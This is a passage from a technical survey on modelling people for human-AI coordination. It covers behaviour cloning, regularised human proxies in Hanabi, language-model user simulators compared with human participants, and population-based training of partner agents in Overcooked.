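To check this with real mistakes, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players underestimated gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers cloned this behaviour and treated the clone as the true human policy. As they moved the assumed policy from near-perfect play towards the clone, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the only unknown was a single number, and the theory sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that full knowledge of the human policy would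 identify one correct reward. The theory also treats the person's policy as fixed, an assumption that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds throughout earlier work on suboptimal people.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong decision model still yields a well-defined reward, which need not be the person's own, and the output may show no sign of the error. In Kim and colleagues' traffic data, however, the choice of planning model affected the inferred reward less than it affected the predictions. The rewards from the limited-foresight and unlimited-foresight models had a correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, close to the agreement between repeated runs of the same model. But these people's true rewards are unknown, and both models assume that people choose by the exponential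 rule, so the models could agree and both be wrong.

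## Simulated people learned from human data

Designers who have recordings of people doing a task can train a program to imitate them, mistakes included, without a theory of how people err. They can then use the program to train an agent or to test it. Carroll and colleagues did both in the game Overcooked, with about 16 games per kitchen. Later projects have drawn on more than 100,000 games. Language models now play the customer or the user when developers train and test conversational agents.

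### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning turns imitation into prediction. Each example in the data pairs a history $h_i$, which is everything a person had seen and done up to decision $i$, with the action $a_i$ that they then took. A neural network with adjustable parameters $\phi$ gives every possible action a probability, and training looks for the parameters that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\phi(a_i \mid h_i).$$

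If the network gave the recorded action a probability of 50%, that decision adds 0.69 to the sum. At 1% it adds 4.6, so the largest additions come from actions the network rated very unlikely. When the same history appears many times, the loss is lowest if the network's probabilities match how often people chose each action. The formula does not include the reward, so a harmless step to the left counts as much as the decision that settles the game.

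The network learns only from the situations in its human data, and its own small errors can take it into situations that people never reached. If a clone errs on 0.1% of timesteps in a 400-step game of Overcooked and each error wastes one timestep, it loses 0.4 timesteps per game on average. If instead its first error leaves it in a situation so unfamiliar that it never recovers, it loses about 70 timesteps on average, or about 250 in a game twice as long.

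In the worst case, then, the damage grows with the square of the game's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no imitation method can avoid this, even one that can ask the expert what to do as it plays. But *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that cloning often works well in practice. If the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and has enough data, its error rate can fall to zero, so no errors accumulate.

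A clone can also average different people into one who does not exist. In the cup handover example, suppose each person always uses the same end of the table, and 60% of people use the first end. A clone whose only input is the current state learns to choose independently at each handover, picking the first end 60% of the time. Every real person uses the same end ten times in a row, but the clone has only a 0.6% chance of doing so. An agent that trains with this clone gains nothing by remembering earlier handovers, so it never learns to adapt to each person.

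The solution is to include the clone's own past actions in the history. After one handover, that record shows which kind of person the clone is imitating, and the average loss over ten handovers can fall from 0.67 to 0.07. This works only if the recordings of each person are long enough to show the habit.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the clone

A clone can learn to recover from its errors by practising the task with reinforcement learning. But if it practises with a copy of itself and nothing holds it back, it can drift into private conventions like any other self-play agent. Designers therefore add a penalty for departing from the original clone and minimise

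$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid h)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the policy earns more reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is the fixed clone. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the new policy must follow the clone. The objective resembles the earlier formula for limited effort, but the clone replaces the default habits $q$, and the two policies appear in the opposite order inside the divergence. The habits now come from data, so the designer no longer has to guess them.

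The penalty for removing a rare blunder is much smaller than for removing a common habit. Suppose the clone makes a careless play 1% of the time in some situation and a safe one otherwise. Cutting the careless play to 0.01% adds only 0.04 to the divergence. If the clone instead follows a habit 40% of the time, cutting it to 1% adds 1.18, about thirty times as much. Practice can therefore remove rare blunders with little penalty while leaving common habits in place, including inefficient ones.

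### The Hanabi challenge

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used this method to build stand-ins for human Hanabi players. Their data came from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, a website for playing Hanabi. All the players followed the H-group conventions, which are more a collection of techniques that players learn and mix than a single strategy.

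The researchers first trained clones with a memory of the game so far. They shuffled the card colours at random during training so that the clones would treat all colours alike. They then trained each clone with copies of itself for five billion timesteps under the penalty, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3. This produced four human proxies, two for each number of players.

The clones' small errors can do a lot of damage because three misplayed cards end a game of Hanabi with a score of 0. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored 0 in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. After practice, no proxy scored 0 in more than 0.34% of games. Average scores rose by 3 to 4 points with two players and by about 14 to 16 with three.

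Becoming better players made the proxies slightly worse at predicting people. In two-player games not used for training, the clones' top prediction matched the human action 67% of the time and the proxies' 63%. In three-player games, the figures were 51% for the clones and 44% for the proxies. Hanabi often allows several sensible moves, and in two-player games the human action was among the proxies' four most likely actions 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did, on 45% and 48% of the turns when a hint was possible, compared with 47% in the human games.

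The penalty was essential. In an appendix, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* reports the effect of setting $\lambda$ to zero and changing nothing else. The policies soon played badly even with copies of themselves and recovered only slowly, and they coordinated poorly with the proxies and the clones. This collapse did not occur under other training settings.

These checks compare the proxies with recorded games or with programs trained on such games. No person played with a proxy, and Dizdarević and colleagues describe such games as the ultimate validation, which has yet to be done. The recordings are also skewed towards successful play. The two-player training games averaged 23.09 points out of 25, and none scored 0. Fukushima and Puphal, in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, collected games from the same site that averaged 18.52. The proxies are therefore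 probably best treated as models of experienced players when they play well.

For the challenge itself, the researchers kept the proxies on a private server and published only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. Entrants register in advance and get one evaluation of 1,000 games, which stops them from tuning an agent to the proxies. A second, optional test measures how well an agent predicts human actions in unseen games. The first results were as follows:

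| Agent | Human data | Score, two players | Score, three players | Prediction loss, two players (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxies | full | 22.76 | 20.86 | 0.54 |
| Best response to a clone | full | 22.59 | 18.80 | 5.00 |
| Off-Belief Learning | none | 21.04 | not tested | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | small | 19.41 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
| Best response to a population of self-play agents | none | 14.01 | 11.55 | 3.52 |
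| Self-play with relabelled colours | none | 13.91 | 12.87 | 7.81 |
| Clone plus penalised practice | small | 12.76 | 14.03 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 | 12.60 |
| Clone | small | 2.12 | 3.31 | 0.86 |

The best agent without human data was trained with Off-Belief Learning, which teaches an agent to rely on what hints literally reveal rather than on arbitrary conventions. It beat every agent that learned from the small set of two-player games. Penalised practice, which had produced the proxies from the full data, reached only 12.76 with the small set, probably because the penalty kept the agent close to a clone that averaged 2.12. A best response, which is not kept close to the clone's own play, did much better with two players but slightly worse with three.

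With the full data, the best response to a clone came within 0.2 points of the proxies in two-player games. That result overstates how well the method works, because its training partner and the test proxies learned from the same recordings.

Language models have not closed the gap either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, averaged 5.43 points over 100 two-player games, and 9.91 when its instructions described the H-group conventions. Chirra and colleagues later paired programs written by newer models with a bot from the same challenge. GPT-5.5's programs averaged 13.68, while an Off-Belief Learning agent averaged 19.70.

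Some evidence from real players suggests that regularising towards human play helps. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) keeps imitation, reinforcement learning and look-ahead search close to a policy learned from human games. In two large experiments with people, the resulting agent did better than an ordinary best response to a plain clone. Expert players scored surprisingly low with a varied set of unfamiliar partners, so human performance is not always a demanding benchmark. The method needs a great deal of human data, and the paper suggests a personalised version that would follow each player's style in repeated games.

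### Language models as users

A conversational agent also has a partner, the person who types the next message. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies models of users alongside models of web pages and computer terminals, because all of them predict what an agent will see after it acts. A user model is an effective transition $P_\theta$ with replies in place of movements.

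There are two common ways to build a user simulator. The easier is to instruct a general-purpose language model to play a user with a certain goal. The other is to fine-tune a model, training it further on records of real conversations to predict what people wrote. The fine-tuning loss is the same as in behaviour cloning, with $h_i$ as the conversation so far and $a_i$ as the user's next message, which the model predicts piece by piece.

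Developers train large language models to be helpful assistants, which makes them an odd choice for simulating an impatient customer. Role-playing with these models is still appealing because they write fluently and the method needs no human data.

### A comparison with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulators differ from people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Each task gives a customer a goal, such as changing a flight or returning an order, and gives the agent a database and a set of company rules. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers had 451 people do so instead, across 165 tasks, with three separate groups covering every task. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

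Four of their measures concern behaviour:

- Communication style covers length, politeness and similar features. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%.
- Information pattern covers how much a user reveals at a time. A person might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulator gives a full name, email address, order number and date in one message. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned to write like a user, included 4.8 such identifiers per message, and people 2.6.
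- Clarification covers how users express doubt and certainty. GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate. UserLM-8B erred the other way, sounding certain in 10.6% of messages when people did so in 1.0%.
- Error reaction covers what users do when things go wrong. People complained and blamed the agent more, while simulators politely tried another approach. GPT-4o changed tack in 19.1% of its messages and people in 8.4%.

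For each feature, with $M$ as the simulator's rate and $H$ as the human rate, the score is

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H},$$

which reaches 100 when the rates are equal. GPT-4o's politeness scores 48 and its share of short messages scores 7. Averaging the features within each of the four measures gives $D_1$ to $D_4$. An overall index then adds two further parts:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big).$$

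ECE is the average gap, across five levels of task difficulty, between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and its success rate with people. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

The best simulator, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the human groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Style accounts for about two-fifths of the difference, with the simulator scoring 45 and people 87. The simulator came much closer to people on information pattern (87 against 98) and error reaction (88 against 94). A politer customer probably matters less to an agent's training than one who volunteers every detail, so the overall score is a poor measure of how much harm a simulator would do.

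More worryingly, the agent completed more tasks with most of the general-purpose simulators (up to 77.8%) than with people (63.6%). Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to an "easy mode" in which simulated customers keep cooperating when the agent makes mistakes and never leave it to work with incomplete information. This explanation fits the behavioural measures, but the study did not change one behaviour at a time to see which raised success. The counts of error reactions also cover all messages, including those that followed no error.

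Simulators were unreliable as judges too. When people and models rated the agent after each conversation, GPT-5.1 rated it as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the scale, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as complete. The benchmark's automatic reward, which checks whether the database ends up in the right state, matched people's judgements even less well. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that earned no reward, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that earned it. Some of these mismatches may be people's mistakes, since a customer cannot see a wrong entry in the database. Other audits have found faults in the tasks and rewards themselves.

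On 50 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt that described the differences and told it to behave more like the people in their study. Some features moved closer to the human rates, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the gap in success rates widened. The four models fine-tuned to imitate people did no better than the general-purpose ones. UserLM-8B scored 62.0, and the agent succeeded less often with each of the four than with people. The researchers attribute this lower success rate to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

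All the participants came from one mostly English-speaking American population and were role-playing. A real customer who could lose the price of a flight might be even less patient.

### Which simulators produce better assistants

A simulator can differ from people in ways that do not matter for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) therefore judged simulators by the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of one small language model by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. Each conversation lasted up to five exchanges, and the reward came from two other language models, which scored the assistant from 0 to 10.

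All the simulators in the main comparison were built on the same model, Qwen2.5-14B. Three were role-players: a plain one, one whose conversations began with a real user's first message, and one with random personality instructions such as "be impatient". For the fourth, the researchers fine-tuned the model on user messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

For the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. At each turn they chose the better of two replies, shown side by side from anonymous assistants, and the conversation continued from there. The assistant trained with the plain role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the original (95% confidence interval 54.3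 to 61.8) and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-player (53.4 to 61.1).

Testing only with the plain role-player would not have revealed the role-player's failure. With the role-player as the user, the assistant trained with it improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 on the judges' scores during training. That assistant scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator as the user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-player, which it had not trained with. It also scored highest with a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later conversations. Like cross-play between agents, testing an assistant with a simulator it did not train with can expose a problem without recruiting people.

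Another test used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the next reply and judges check it against a list of requirements. The original assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training with the three role-players, in order of increasing realism, raised this to 53.6%, 56.6% and 57.7%, and training with the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 61.5%. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plain role-player was largest for creative writing and negligible for mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user.

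A larger role-player did not help significantly, but larger fine-tuned simulators did. Assistants that trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, respectively.

WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulators because its conversations come from the same collection they learned from. The human test does not have this problem, and its result is clear but modest. However, it covers only writing tasks and small assistants. Only one assistant was trained with each simulator, so the confidence intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

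Human data seem to help most when they come from the kind of task that the agent will face. This may explain why fine-tuned simulators did worse than the best role-players in the customer-service study, which seems to conflict with the results above. UserLM-8B learned from WildChat by much the same method as Suh and colleagues' simulator. But its training conversations were open-ended chats, and in τ-bench it had to follow a detailed script about a booking or an order.

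### Does better prediction make a better partner?

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the larger fine-tuned simulators predicted human messages better and also produced better assistants. This partly supports the idea that a simulator's value lies only in predicting people. If that were entirely true, designers could choose a simulator by its loss on recorded data and skip the resource-intensive tests.

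The gains can be very unequal, though. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, measured prediction by perplexity, the exponential of the behaviour-cloning loss. A perplexity of 17 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words or word fragments. A role-playing model with 4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 17.48 on real users' messages. Fine-tuning cut this to 4.05, and a version that also learned to write a private assessment of the assistant before each message reached 3.65.

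Assistants trained with these three simulators and the same outside judge met 39.8%, 40.6% and 41.1% of WildBench's requirements, up from 28.8% before training. Nearly all of the improvement occurred whichever simulator was used. When the third simulator's own ratings replaced the outside judge, the figure was 41.4%, and training took less than half the computing power. People did not test these assistants.

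The Hanabi results show more clearly that predicting people and playing well with them are different skills. The small-data clone predicted human moves better than any other agent without access to the full data, but it played very badly, averaging 2.12 points with the proxies. It was still a valuable training partner in two-player games, where the best response to it averaged 19.41. That best response predicted human moves very poorly, with a loss of 10.82, which suggests that an agent can work well with people without acting like them.

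The mismatch arises partly because the loss counts every action equally. Suppose 95% of a person's actions are routine and 5% decide whether the team succeeds. One clone predicts 99% of the routine actions and 50% of the decisive ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.6%. A second predicts 95% of the routine actions and 90% of the decisive ones, for 94.8%. The first is more accurate overall, but an agent that trains with it learns little about the decisive actions.

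Prediction tests also cover only situations from the human data, since the proxy has to predict the next action from a history that real people produced. During training, the learning agent changes what it does and takes the proxy into situations that no person in the data encountered. Even a proxy that predicts recorded actions perfectly may behave strangely there, and the agent may learn to exploit that behaviour. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, therefore tests whether a simulator reproduces what the user did in the recorded session and whether it responds as that user would have when the agent acts differently. For example, if the original user complained about a change and a new agent never makes that change, the simulated user should not make the complaint.

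### Proxies as tests

Simulated people can also be used to test agents rather than train them, and the strongest argument for this is cost. Zhou, Sun and colleagues needed 451 people to test one agent on 165 tasks, and a developer who changes the agent would have to start again. A simulator can repeat the same test for every version. It also never tires or gets better at the task between agents, so comparisons are cleaner. *MirrorBench* (2026) notes that SimulatorArena, an earlier study, found strong agreement between simulated and human rankings of assistants on mathematics tutoring and document writing.

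If simulated customers add ten points to every agent's success rate, the rates are wrong but the ranking is still correct. Rankings become unreliable when a simulator raises some agents' scores more than others', for example by supplying details that an agent failed to ask for. *Wrong Together* (2026) therefore recommends checking success rates and the differences between agents separately, and checking any correction of simulated results against human evidence.

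Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the scores. The simulated customers were also less accurate stand-ins for some groups of people than for others.

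*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows how such errors can hide the difference between good and bad work. The researchers replayed a session in which a user had asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner, using the same simulated user with two different agents. One agent delivered both images, while the other delivered only written prompts that the user could paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results perfect.

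Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then tested whether existing checks on simulators would detect such faults. They altered a simulator in ten ways, for example by telling it to approve broken work, to favour one agent or to forget the user's requirements. Three earlier sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten faults. The behavioural index from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. That index compares averages over many conversations, and a simulator can match the average politeness and message length of real users while pursuing the wrong goal in every conversation. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is fit for testing, at least in the coding and design sessions studied. The measures that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues developed detected all ten faults, but the same group chose both the faults and the measures.

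In a comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions, greater realism again didn't bring more accurate rankings of agents. The reference ranking ordered nine agents by how satisfied real users seemed. SimulatorArena's simulator put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. A newer simulator that ran on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like real users and kept closer to each user's goals and manner, but it got only 26 pairs right. Simulated users also still give agents too much help, even with newer models. A simulator that ran on GPT-5.6 Terra included code in its messages about three and a half times as often as real users did, and sometimes told the agent which line to fix.

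Simulators can still be useful for testing, but these problems limit what they can establish without people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues propose comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area the test covers. If the agents rank the same way with people on that set, developers have some reason to trust the rest of the simulation results. Work on games already does something similar. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* tested its Overcooked agents first with human proxies and then with people, who did not know which method had produced their partner. Developers have to repeat the check as agents improve, because a simulator that was accurate for earlier agents may not be accurate for agents that behave differently.

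## Training with a varied population of artificial partners

Recordings of people are slow to collect and never cover every way of playing. Designers can instead train a set of artificial partners that behave in different ways and have the agent practise with all of them, which requires no human data. A person who later works with the agent may resemble one of these partners. If not, the agent may still have learned how to adjust to unfamiliar partners. Much of the research on zero-shot coordination takes this approach.

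### The two-stage recipe

In the first stage, designers train partner policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ and then freeze them, so that they stop learning. In the second stage, the agent plays each game with a partner drawn at random from this set, $\mathcal{P}$, and learns to maximise its average return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_p \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[S(\pi, \pi_p)\big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(\pi, \pi_i).$$

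The solution is the best response to the set, which takes the place of the human population.

In population-based training, the agents learn together, and Strouse and colleagues point out that a shared reward encourages them all to play the same way. Frozen partners keep their habits even when the agent coordinates badly with them, so the agent has to do all the adjusting.

The agent also needs a memory of the game so far, because the state does not show which partner it has. In the cup-handing task, an agent that practises with some partners who always use one end and others who always use the other can learn to copy each partner's first choice. The same policy works for people with fixed habits who split 60–40 between the two ends, although the designers never measured that split.

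### Random seeds and half-trained partners

Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced, gets its variety from ordinary self-play. They trained 32 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the chance events of training. Separate runs can settle on different conventions, as with the two ends of the table. The researchers also saved copies of each agent, called checkpoints, before training, when it earned half its final reward, and at the end. This gave them 96 partners at three levels of skill without extra training.

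The checkpoints mattered most. With a human proxy as partner, the agent and proxy delivered 10.6 soups per game when the training set included checkpoints and 4.7 when it held only finished agents. With untrained partners, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Varying the partners' network size and memory raised the human-proxy score from 4.7 to 7.0, but added nothing when the set already had checkpoints. One likely reason is that people stand still much of the time in this game, while finished self-play agents rarely do. An agent that trains only with finished agents therefore gets little practice with a partner who is in the way.

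In the human test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games. They delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, by population-based training or with a human clone ($p < 0.001$ for each), and they preferred it as a partner. The comparison with the clone was not very demanding, though, because the researchers recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and used half of that data to build the clone for training.

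Checkpoints add less skilled partners, but their mistakes come from incomplete training and may differ from a person's. The set may still lack a skilled cook with an odd habit, because the method does not make agents trained from separate seeds settle on different conventions.

### An entropy bonus

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore reward partners for differing from the rest of the set. Let $\bar\pi$ be the average of the partners' policies. Each partner trains with copies of itself on the reward

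$$R(s,a) - \alpha \log \bar\pi(a \mid s), \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An action that the partners take 80% of the time in some state earns a bonus of $0.22\alpha$, and one they take 20% of the time earns $1.61\alpha$. On average the bonus equals $\alpha$ times the entropy of $\bar\pi$, a measure of how evenly the population spreads its choices.

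Because the bonus depends only on the average policy, it cannot tell habits from noise. If one partner always uses the first end of the table and another always uses the second, $\bar\pi$ is 50–50 and its entropy is 0.69. Two partners who both choose at random produce the same $\bar\pi$ and the same entropy, yet an agent can learn to adapt only to the pair with habits. Zhang and colleagues measure variety in a way that separates the two cases, by subtracting each partner's own randomness:

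$$D = H(\bar\pi) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(\pi_i),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, averaged over states. The pair with habits scores 0.69 and the random pair scores 0. When Zhang and colleagues compared partners two at a time, they found that two of eight partners trained with the entropy bonus were almost identical in Forced Coordination (0.005).

Zhao and colleagues also changed how often the agent trains with each partner. An agent that maximises its average score can neglect difficult partners, because it can score more points with easy ones. So they ranked the partners from easiest to hardest, updated the ranking as the agent learned, and drew each partner with a probability proportional to the cube of its rank. With their 15 partners (five agents at three checkpoints), the hardest appears in 23% of games and the easiest in fewer than one in 10,000.

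They derive a guarantee from this. Suppose the agent earns at least $C$ with every partner in the set, and a person's probability for every action in every state is within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of some partner's. Then the agent earns at least

$$C(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

with that person over $T$ timesteps. In a 400-timestep game, $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ guarantees 67% of $C$, but $\varepsilon = 1\%$ guarantees less than 2%. No real person is likely to match an artificial partner that closely, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

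When paired with a human proxy, the agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens, although Zhao and colleagues gave Fictitious Co-Play ten training partners instead of its usual 32. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk also scored higher on average with the new agent, and about as high as pairs of people had scored together.

### Partners who want something else

Partners that differ in seed, checkpoint or entropy bonus are still trained for the same score. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed the problem with a kitchen where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner that Fictitious Co-Play produced made only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with these partners added onions to it and ruined the order.

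Yu and colleagues give each partner a hidden reward of its own,

$$R_w(s, a, b) = \phi(s, a, b)^\top w,$$

where $\phi$ counts events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights $w$ make each event attractive or unpleasant. They draw the weights at random. For each draw, one policy learns to maximise $R_w$ while its teammate learns to maximise the ordinary score. They then keep the partners whose event counts differ most, and combine them with an equal number trained by Zhao and colleagues' method.

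Hidden rewards can in theory produce any fixed human policy, since Yu and colleagues prove that every such policy is a stable solution under some reward. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's result that goals cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The flexibility is useful here because the designers want varied behaviour and don't need to know anyone's real goals. In practice the variety is narrower, because the designers choose which events the rewards can include. A preference for walking clockwise, for example, gets no weight unless somebody thought to include it.

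The method solved the tomato problem. With a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the agent earned 277.9, while agents trained with three other population methods earned between 16 and 23. This partner was not in the training set, but its preference was exactly the kind that the event weights describe.

Sixty volunteers then played with the agents in five groups, one for each kitchen. They played freely at first and liked this agent best. When told to score as highly as possible, they did about equally well with all the agents in two simple kitchens and better with this one in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, they averaged 383 with it and 317 to 324 with the others. In the tomato kitchen, it was the only agent that ever added a tomato to a pot that already held tomatoes. With people who preferred onions, it scored 340, close to the other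 agents' 325 to 344.

### A generative model of partners

A set of 36 partners, or even 96, is still a list. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, replace the list with a model that can produce new partners without limit. Their method, GAMMA, has two networks. An encoder reads a recorded game and compresses a player's style into a short list of numbers, $z$. A decoder predicts the player's next action from $z$ and what the player has already seen and done. Training minimises

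$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\Big] + \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the game, $q$ the encoder, $p$ the decoder and $\eta$ a weight. The left-hand term is the behaviour-cloning loss with $z$ as an extra input, so the model does not have to merge different players into one average player. The right-hand term keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. Designers can then draw a random $z$ from that curve before each game and let the decoder play as the partner. Codes that fall between those of two recorded players produce a blend of their styles.

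The recorded games can come from artificial partners, people or both. To steer the model towards people, Liang and colleagues encode a small number of human games, 20 to 50 in their experiments, and draw new codes from a bell curve centred on the average human code. They also train the networks further on the human games. The centring is crude because if half the players had a code of −2 and half had +2, the centre would be 0, a style that nobody has.

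Eighty people tested nine agents in Counter Circuit and a harder version with two ingredients. In the harder kitchen, people averaged 64 points with the agent trained directly on an entropy-bonus population and 88 with one trained on GAMMA's model of the same population. The version of GAMMA steered with human data did best in both kitchens, beating the strongest existing method by 60% in one and 43% in the other. In the harder kitchen, the strongest existing method was Carroll and colleagues' training with a human clone, which reverses Strouse and colleagues' result. Human data may help more when a task allows more strategies.

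A generative model cannot produce behaviour that is entirely absent from its training data. One of the artificial populations never made tomato soup, so the model trained on it never did either, and the resulting agent performed badly with people.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) uses a generative model of partners to search for those with whom the agent does much worse than it could. An unrestricted search would find partners that always sabotage the task, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Limiting the search to partners the model can produce keeps them cooperative.

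### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Environment Cooperation Enables Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Coordination*, instead train a single agent by self-play in many different kitchens, using a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ layouts. An agent that always trains in one kitchen can develop conventions with its copies, such as a fixed route or a preferred pot. These conventions don't work in a new kitchen, so an agent trained in many kitchens has to learn what they call "general norms", which may also suit other partners. People scored higher with this agent than with one from population-based training, and rated it above the leading methods.

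Changing the kitchen removes only the conventions that depend on the floor plan. Agents can agree to meet at the left goal, or at the right one, in any room with two goals. This would explain why agents trained on varied layouts still did worse with new partners in Zhang and colleagues' two-goal task. They also trained several such agents in Overcooked and compared what they did in identical positions. When holding an onion below one of the pots in the Counter Circuit layout, some agents tended to walk left and others tended to move up towards the pot.

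### Cross-Environment Co-Play

These leftover differences can themselves supply variety. In Cross-Environment Co-Play, Zhang and colleagues combine varied partners with varied kitchens. In the first stage, they train several agents separately by self-play, each across generated kitchens:

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\big[S(\pi, \pi; m)\big],$$

where $m$ is a kitchen drawn from the generator $\mathcal{M}$. Six agents, each saved early, midway and late in training, form the frozen set of partners. In the second stage, a new agent meets a random partner in a random kitchen and maximises

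$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\; \pi_p \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[S(\pi, \pi_p; m)\big].$$

Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine the two kinds of variety, without much success. When both the partner and the room change from game to game, the agent has a lot to work out from the score alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore give it a second task, predicting the next state. A network with memory condenses everything the agent has seen into an internal state $z_t$, from which it both chooses its action $a_t$ and makes the prediction. The added loss is

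$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\big],$$

and training maximises $J - \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$, where $\lambda$ weights the prediction task. If the partner is standing at a pot with an onion, the agent can predict the pot's contents only by judging whether the partner will drop the onion in. In effect, the agent learns to estimate $P_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$ for whichever partner and kitchen it currently has. Without the prediction task, scores with agents from other training runs fell clearly.

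In the two-goal task, when both the partner and the goal positions were new, this agent scored about twice as high as one trained by self-play across environments. Zhang and colleagues also tested it in the five standard Overcooked kitchens, which they had kept out of its training. Its average cross-play score was higher than those of five methods whose agents were trained separately in each kitchen, and it also had the highest average score with human proxies.

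For the human test, Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people online and assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one 200-timestep game with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. Across the two kitchens, people scored significantly higher with the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent than with any other. They also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way.

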